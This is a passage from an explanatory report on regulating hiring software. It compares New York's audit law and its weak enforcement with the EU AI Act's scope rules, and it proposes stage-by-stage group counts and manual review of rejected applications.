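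Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8, a common rule of thumb in American discrimination cases. The tools may be fair, but the published ratios could easily be a favourable sample. An employer that receives a bad result can stop using the tool or reconsider whether the law covers it, and in either case the public may never see the audit.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement in a December 2025 report. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, and three-quarters never reached the department. Applicants can't complain about a tool they don't know exists, which may help explain why the department had received only two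 complaints.

These findings complicate the argument about scope, because a broader definition would have achieved little with the same enforcement. Part of the problem was that nobody looked carefully at companies already under review. Still, the Comptroller's cases were only "potential", and a clearer test of which tools the law covers would make them easier to settle.

The European register partly addresses this problem. A provider that uses an Article 6(3) exemption has to file an entry that an authority can question, whereas a New York employer that decides its tool is outside the law leaves no public record. But a European provider that decides its system isn't on the high-risk list at all doesn't have to register.

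### How wide the scope should be

A narrow scope encourages employers to avoid the rules, which can be easy to do. They can reduce a tool's formal weight, have it write prose instead of a score, or move the real selection to an earlier step. None of these changes makes hiring fairer, and moving the selection can make it less fair, because nobody then measures the step where the inequality occurs. Some employers will do this without bad intent, because their lawyers advise them to choose the product with fewer obligations.

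A wide scope also has drawbacks, because almost every tool used before a decision has some influence on it. A program that schedules interviews can lose an applicant the job by offering her only times when she is at work, yet the European Commission reasonably exempts interview schedulers, along with programs that confirm professional licences or acknowledge applications. Putting all of these through a high-risk assessment would use money and attention better spent on the ranking tool. The preamble to the Digital Omnibus acknowledges that compliance with the Act had already proved a heavier burden than expected. It is also hard to decide where legal reviews of military targeting software should stop, and detailed logs of every step create storage and privacy problems.

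Strict rules that make hiring software expensive may also push employers back to unaided human judgement, which New York's law does not audit. Hiring could then get worse, because a recruiter who skims 2,000 applications in a week will also miss nursing licences and may be more biased than the tool.

The European test is the better of the two for deciding which tools matter, because it is based on influence rather than formal weight and treats connected parts as one system. But the provider has to predict that influence before the tool is in use, and customers may use the tool differently. The SCHUFA test is more accurate because it is based on actual use, but it is usually applied only after someone has been refused and gone to court.

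Employers could avoid much of the argument over definitions by counting how many people from each group enter and leave every stage of the process, whether a person, a fixed rule or a learning system runs it. In the invented example, these counts would have exposed the rule on employment gaps at once. Only a stage with a large unexplained difference between groups would then need a full audit. Most large employers already have these numbers in their recruitment software, so the extra work would be small.

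Such counts have limits. If a company chooses three men and one woman from 20 male and 20 female applicants, the ratio is 0.33, but that could easily be due to chance. A difference between groups may also reflect a genuine requirement of the job. European employers often lack data on ethnicity, partly because the GDPR restricts its collection. The amended AI Act now permits providers and users of any AI system to process such data to detect and correct bias, but only where strictly necessary and under strict safeguards. It does not require anyone outside the high-risk rules to do so.

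Group counts also can't reveal errors that affect all groups equally. If the summarising tool loses one professional licence in 20, whoever holds it, every ratio could be 1.0 while qualified people of every group disappear from the search results. To catch these errors, somebody has to compare the tool's output with the original applications. Rereading 50 rejected applications in full, at five minutes each, would take a recruiter about four hours. If the tool made a serious error in one application in 20, a random sample of 50 would contain at least one about 92% of the time.
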